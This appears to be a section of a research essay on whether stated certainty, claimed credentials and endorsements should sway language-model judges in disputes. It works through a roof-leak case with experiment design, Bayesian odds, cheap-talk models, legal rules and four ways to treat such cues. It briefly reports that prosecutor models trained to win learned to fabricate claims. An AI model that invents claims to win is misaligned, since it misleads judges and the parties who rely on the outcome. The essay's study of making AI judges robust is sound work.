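*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) offers a method that pairs an emotional argument with an unemotional one for the same side of a question. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to remove the emotion but keep the meaning. Judges compared first the original and then the rewritten version with the unemotional argument. This design avoids a direct comparison of the two versions, which might prompt judges to apply a general belief about whether emotion should count.

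Chen and Eger also had people check the rewrites. Raters gave a sample an average of 4.5 out of 5 for keeping the content, and other readers who compared the arguments confirmed that the rewritten ones were less emotional. Changing the emotion left the human ranking unchanged in about 54% to 62% of cases, and the rankings of eleven language models unchanged in about 48% to 68%. Some of the changes in ranking may have been noise.

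In a dispute, the opponent's statement could serve as the anchor. The experiment would vary four things:

- **Cue:** one party's statement has a booster, a credential or an endorsement, or has none of them.
- **Text:** the judge reads the original or a restyled version.
- **Truth:** the party with the cue is right or wrong.
- **Party:** the cue belongs to one side in half the trials and to the other side in the rest.

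The researchers would need cases with a known answer, such as invented building files in which they had decided what caused the leak. Let *p* be the share of cases that the judge decides for the party whose statement carries the cue, or would carry it in the version without one. Then:

effect before restyling = *p*(cue, original) − *p*(no cue, original)

effect after restyling = *p*(cue, restyled) − *p*(no cue, restyled)

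protection = effect before − effect after

Suppose adding "definitely" raises the homeowner's win rate from 50% to 60% in the original wording, but only from 51% to 53% after restyling. The effect falls from 10 points to 2, so restyling provides 8 points of protection. Researchers should also restyle the version without the cue, because rewording alone can change a verdict. They should calculate protection separately for true and false claims, because a method would do harm if it made judges ignore experts only when the experts were right.

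To test the effect of credentials, researchers would omit them from one group of rewrites and state them in a plain sentence in another. If the judge deferred as much to the plain sentence as to the original, the credential itself would be responsible rather than its presentation. Researchers would also need to check each rewrite for changes in stated certainty, because an accidentally altered hedge could look like an effect of plainer style. Changing the facts in some cases would show whether the judge still responds to evidence.

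Such an experiment would need about 3,100 cases for each of the four win rates to have an 80% chance of detecting 5 percentage points of protection, assuming win rates near 50% and independent cases. Using the same cases for all four would reduce that number, but it would probably still be far above the 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

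## Whether stated certainty and claimed expertise should count as evidence

A judge may be right to change its verdict because a party sounds sure or claims to be an engineer. People who know about roofs should diagnose leaks better than people who don't, and speakers often sound surer of what they know. How much weight these cues deserve depends on how well they separate true claims from false ones, and on how easily a party with a false claim can produce them.

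### The case for using the cues

The evidence that confidence tracks knowledge is stronger within one person's answers than between people. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a study in which the correlation between a person's confidence and accuracy averaged 0.48, despite large differences between individuals. They doubt that this extends to eyewitnesses, who may overstate their confidence because they feel they ought to know, having been there. In the leak dispute, the judge also has to consider that the homeowner may just say "definitely" a lot.

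Experts make more accurate predictions than novices, according to research cited in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*. But they also claim more precision, so the two groups often overestimate their precision by similar amounts. Experience can raise confidence without raising accuracy, especially when people seldom get prompt, clear feedback. The homeowner's twenty years would be better evidence if the homeowner had spent them opening up roofs to check their diagnoses.

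### How much a cue should move the judge

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(cue | claim true) / P(cue | claim false)

Suppose the judge starts at even odds that a party is right, and parties in such disputes say "certain" 90% of the time when they are right and 60% of the time when they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a statement of certainty raises the odds to 1.5 to 1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. If every party says "certain" whether right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

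With the same figures, saying "certain" raises the probability that a party is right by 10 points, but leaving the word out lowers it by 30. Only 10% of parties who are right leave it out, against 40% of those who are wrong, so the ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls to 0.2. Brown and colleagues' judge also reacted more to a hedge than to a booster, though nothing in their experiment indicates that it was reasoning this way.

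With two parties, the wording of both counts as evidence. Assume that exactly one party is right, that both have the habits above, and that, given who is right, neither party's wording affects the other's. If both say "certain", the cues cancel. If only the homeowner says it, the ratio is 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the probability that the homeowner is right rises to 0.86.

That would be a serious error if the contractor were just a cautious speaker. Suppose the contractor says "certain" only 10% of the time when right and 5% of the time when wrong. Leaving the word out is then almost no evidence that the contractor is wrong, and the correct probability is about 0.61. The judge would need information about each party's speaking habits to tell these cases apart, but it usually has only one statement from each.

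Endorsements need a further check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers what a second expert's agreement adds once a listener already knows the first expert's opinion. It multiplies the ratio by:

P(second agrees | first believes it, claim true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, claim false)

If the second expert follows the first equally often whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This is so whether the second expert follows the first always or only 40% of the time. An inspector who signed the homeowner's report without looking at the roof would therefore add nothing, unlike one who examined the roof separately or who looked for flaws in the homeowner's reasoning and could have found them. "Any competent inspector would agree" refers to no actual inspection, so on this analysis it only restates the homeowner's opinion.

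### Claims that cost nothing

All these calculations depend on how often parties say "certain" when they are wrong. Saying it takes no effort, and the homeowner presumably wants to win regardless of what happened to the roof. If the word improved a party's chances, someone with a false claim would have as much reason to use it as someone with a true one. Once both used it equally often, the judge could learn nothing from it.

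Economists call such costless, uncheckable messages cheap talk. In the classic model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a better-informed sender messages a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing only their own strategy, the sender in effect reveals only a range that contains the truth. A roofer who earns slightly more from bigger jobs might credibly convey that damage is "minor" or "serious", but not exactly how bad it is.

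MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives two extreme cases. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything. If one's gain is always the other's loss, the receiver can do no better than ignore the messages. A party and a judge fall between these extremes, since both want the party to win when it is right. But if the party wants to win whether or not it is right, and the judge has only two possible verdicts, the party will choose whichever wording wins more often, so the wording can't help the judge.

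This conclusion is too strong for people who dislike lying or fear being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cases where nothing deters lying to cases where lying is impossible, and most parties are probably somewhere in between. The word "certain" may therefore still carry some information when people write their own statements. It should carry less when the writer is a model rewarded for winning, like the prosecutors Wei and colleagues trained, or a chatbot that adds confident wording to everything.

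A similar loss of information has happened in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, an online market for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Before this, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back from employers. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. The release of GPT-4 a month earlier may have contributed. Employers also relied more on the platform's reputation scores, which are harder to fake, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%.

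Anyone can also claim a credential, but a credential can be checked. Suppose homeowners who are engineers are right in 80% of their disputes about leaks, and other homeowners in 50%. If half the people who claim to be engineers really are, someone making an unchecked claim has a 65% chance of being right. If only a tenth are, the chance is 53%. Finding the person's licence number in a register raises the chance to 80%, and such checks remove the benefit of a false claim. But the licence only confirms competence, and an engineer who wants money from a contractor may still distort the facts.

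Models can partly distinguish advice from evidence. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a guessing game, in which a model moved further towards another player's answer when it had secretly seen that answer than when the other player had offered it as advice. It also moved further when the players' rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive. Both differences are in the right direction, but the same study found that models did much worse with real sponsorship messages.

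### How people treat confident speakers

Human judgment is not a safe standard for model judges to copy, because people can mistake confidence for knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had students assess two fictional financial advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise. One adviser's stated confidence roughly matched how often the predictions came true, while the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whose confidence made them think the adviser knew more. Psychologists call this shortcut the confidence heuristic.

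The preference can reverse when a confident speaker turns out to be wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's. In one experiment, as described by the British Psychological Society, people first found the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident witness more credible. From later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that credibility depends more on whether a witness had good reason for the belief than on confidence or accuracy alone.

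In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when each pattern appears. Participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs, with help from an adviser whose average confidence was either 95% or 30%. The researchers made some advisers right every time and others wrong every time, whatever their confidence.

When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they followed accurate advisers more, and confidence made no reliable difference. They also rated confident, inaccurate advisers least credible. Without that feedback, they moved on average 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

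A third group could trade a lottery ticket for feedback. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser did so at least once, against 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence therefore made people less likely to get the feedback that would have exposed unwarranted confidence. Among participants who bought feedback, confidence had no effect on how far they followed the advice, though people who chose to buy it may have been more careful to begin with. Some of Brown and colleagues' judges likewise searched less thoroughly after an expert's note.

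Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. If judges favored moderate confidence in the same way, though, parties would learn to sound moderately confident.

Confidence can also grow after the event without dishonesty. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a police officer might tell a hesitant eyewitness that they had picked the right suspect. The witness would then sound more confident when next asked, and by the trial the jury would see only honest, high confidence. The homeowner's "definitely" might have come about in a similar way, particularly if friends had agreed with them or a chatbot had polished the complaint. An email from the week of the leak would better show how sure they were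 at the time.

### What courts ask of experts and lawyers

Goldman examines how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, which is close to the position of a language-model judge. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record. The record may be the best of these, because a novice who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can often see afterwards whether the repair worked. But a language-model judge without tools, like a juror, can't look up an expert's record.

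A novice can also watch the argument itself. If the contractor answers every point the homeowner makes, and the homeowner answers none, that is some evidence that the contractor knows more, even if the novice can't assess the points. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. *No Trespassing!* agrees that it is extremely unpromising for a novice to settle the issue directly. But a model judge may know enough about roofing to assess some arguments itself, and to that extent it needs the credential less.

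US federal courts require more than credentials from an expert witness. Under Rule 702 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023), a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness must also show that the testimony will probably help, is based on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. According to the official notes, experience alone can be enough, but a witness who relies on it must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it to the facts.

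In one case quoted in the notes, an appeals court received "only the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability" and held that this was not enough. The homeowner has offered much the same three things. According to the notes, forensic experts should also avoid claiming 100% certainty when their method is subjective, and judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

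The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) cites decisions that caution trial judges against declaring a witness an expert in front of the jury, even after accepting the witness as one, because jurors could take the declaration as the court's endorsement. A dispute system that labelled the homeowner's statement "written by a structural engineer" would create the same problem.

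Lawyers face a stricter limit on what they may say about their own case. Rule 3.4, as quoted in slides from the University of Houston Law Center, bars a lawyer at trial from asserting personal knowledge of disputed facts, except when testifying as a witness, or from giving a personal opinion on whether the cause is just or a witness credible. An older American Bar Association code, reproduced in the center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, reasons that if lawyers could vouch for their clients, a lawyer's silence could count against the client. The same reasoning applies directly to boosters. In the example above, silence lowered a party's chances from 0.5 to 0.2, and a ban on vouching removes that penalty for everyone.

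Under the ban, a lawyer can still argue from the evidence for any conclusion. The ban would suit an AI agent that argues for a party, because the agent has not witnessed any of the events. It fits the homeowner less well, because the homeowner is also a witness and can properly report seeing water run in below the flashing.

### Four ways to treat a cue

A dispute system could do any of four things with "As a structural engineer with twenty years' experience" or "definitely":

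- Delete the cue, leaving "The contractor's flashing caused the leak."
- Attribute it: "The homeowner says that they are a structural engineer."
- Verify it and report the result: "The state register lists the homeowner as a licensed structural engineer."
- Ask for the grounds: "What did you see that points to the flashing?"

Deleting confident wording and claimed credentials protects the judge from false credentials and spares the other party a comparison they would lose. Removing "definitely" loses little evidence, because anyone can use the word. But deleting a credential can remove real evidence, which harms genuine experts whose opinions rest on experience that others can't easily see. Many rewriters also delete hedges, even without instructions to do so, and this harms people who hedged because they were unsure.

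The evidence for deletion is indirect. Brown and colleagues tested this on only one judge, and most of a note's influence on that judge came from the accusation itself, which deletion can't remove.

**Attribution** preserves everything in the party's statement without making the system vouch for it. It also reminds the judge that the credential is only a claim, but this is probably weak protection. In Ping and colleagues' experiments, a credential swayed models even when it was plainly the user's own claim. Adding that nobody has checked the credential might help more, since Brown and colleagues' notes had much less effect when the judge was asked to verify the finding. Attribution can also be unfair to a real engineer, because "says that they are" can sound sceptical. A system that used it for one party would need to use it for both.

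**Verification** is the only one of the four that distinguishes real engineers from people who falsely claim to be engineers. It takes time and requires a register or some other record. It works badly for expressions of certainty such as "definitely", since no register lists how often a person is right when they sound sure. A contractor or inspector who appears in many disputes could build up such a record, but a homeowner with one leak could not. Verification most disadvantages experts who are missing from the register, such as a retired roofer who never held a licence or an engineer who qualified abroad. If checking is easy, a judge may take a missing licence as a sign that the party has no expertise. Cui and colleagues raise a similar concern that the shift towards reputation scores could favour established workers over newcomers.

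The experiments on verification are encouraging but limited. Liu and Gao's separate checking step made models more accurate when notes contained false assurances, but it checked claims about code rather than claims about people. A model may also identify track records correctly and still ignore them, as one of Zhang and colleagues' models did. And a judge may give a verified credential too much weight, a danger courts try to avoid by not calling a witness an expert.

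Asking for the grounds of a claim most helps experts without formal credentials, who can explain, for example, that the sealant had split and the stain began directly below it. It also helps people who are honest about their uncertainty. The contractor may be unsure only because nobody has tested the skylight yet, which is a reason for the judge to order a test rather than discount the contractor's account. The closest evidence from human studies is MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's finding that credibility depends on whether a belief was justified. Rule 702 also requires witnesses who rely on experience to explain their grounds.

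Asking parties for their grounds takes another round of submissions and favours people who explain themselves well. The grounds can also be false. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned to fabricate claims, and a chatbot could give any party a plausible account of split sealant. Arguments also swayed Tang and Lin's models, but those arguments always opposed the model's first answer, whether it was right or wrong. The judge therefore needs something to check the grounds against, such as photographs, invoices or an inspection.

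None of these experiments compares the four treatments on the same disputes. On present evidence, the most defensible approach is to delete or ignore boosters, keep hedges, verify a credential where a reliable record exists, and ask for grounds whenever the answer could affect the verdict. That request should go to both parties, since the one without a credential may have better evidence, such as photographs.

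### The right to a full hearing

The main objection to deletion is that it denies a party a full hearing. The homeowner chose those words, and the credential is a factual claim that may be true and relevant, but a judge can't weigh either without seeing it. Courts also prefer to expose weak evidence rather than hide it. According to the notes to Rule 702 in the U.S. Code, judges seldom reject expert testimony, and the usual remedies for shaky but admissible testimony are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions.

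One reply is that no hearing lets a party say everything they would like. The American Bar Association code describes procedural rules as admitting relevant evidence and argument and excluding all other considerations. A homeowner whose "definitely" is removed can still make the accusation and give every fact behind it, just as a lawyer who can't vouch for a client can still argue the whole case. The usual remedies also work less well before a model judge that doesn't question witnesses and may defer to an expert even after finding evidence against that expert.

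This reply justifies removing boosters, but it is weaker when applied to credentials. A court that excludes an expert does so after an objection, and the side calling the witness gets a chance to show that the testimony is reliable. A rewriting model that silently removed a mention of twenty years' experience would give the homeowner no such chance. The system could answer most of this objection by showing each party the rewritten statement and a list of what it removed before the judge reads the statement, and inviting them to supply a licence number or an explanation instead. The American Arbitration Association already has parties confirm its AI's summaries of their claims, so this would add little to an existing step.
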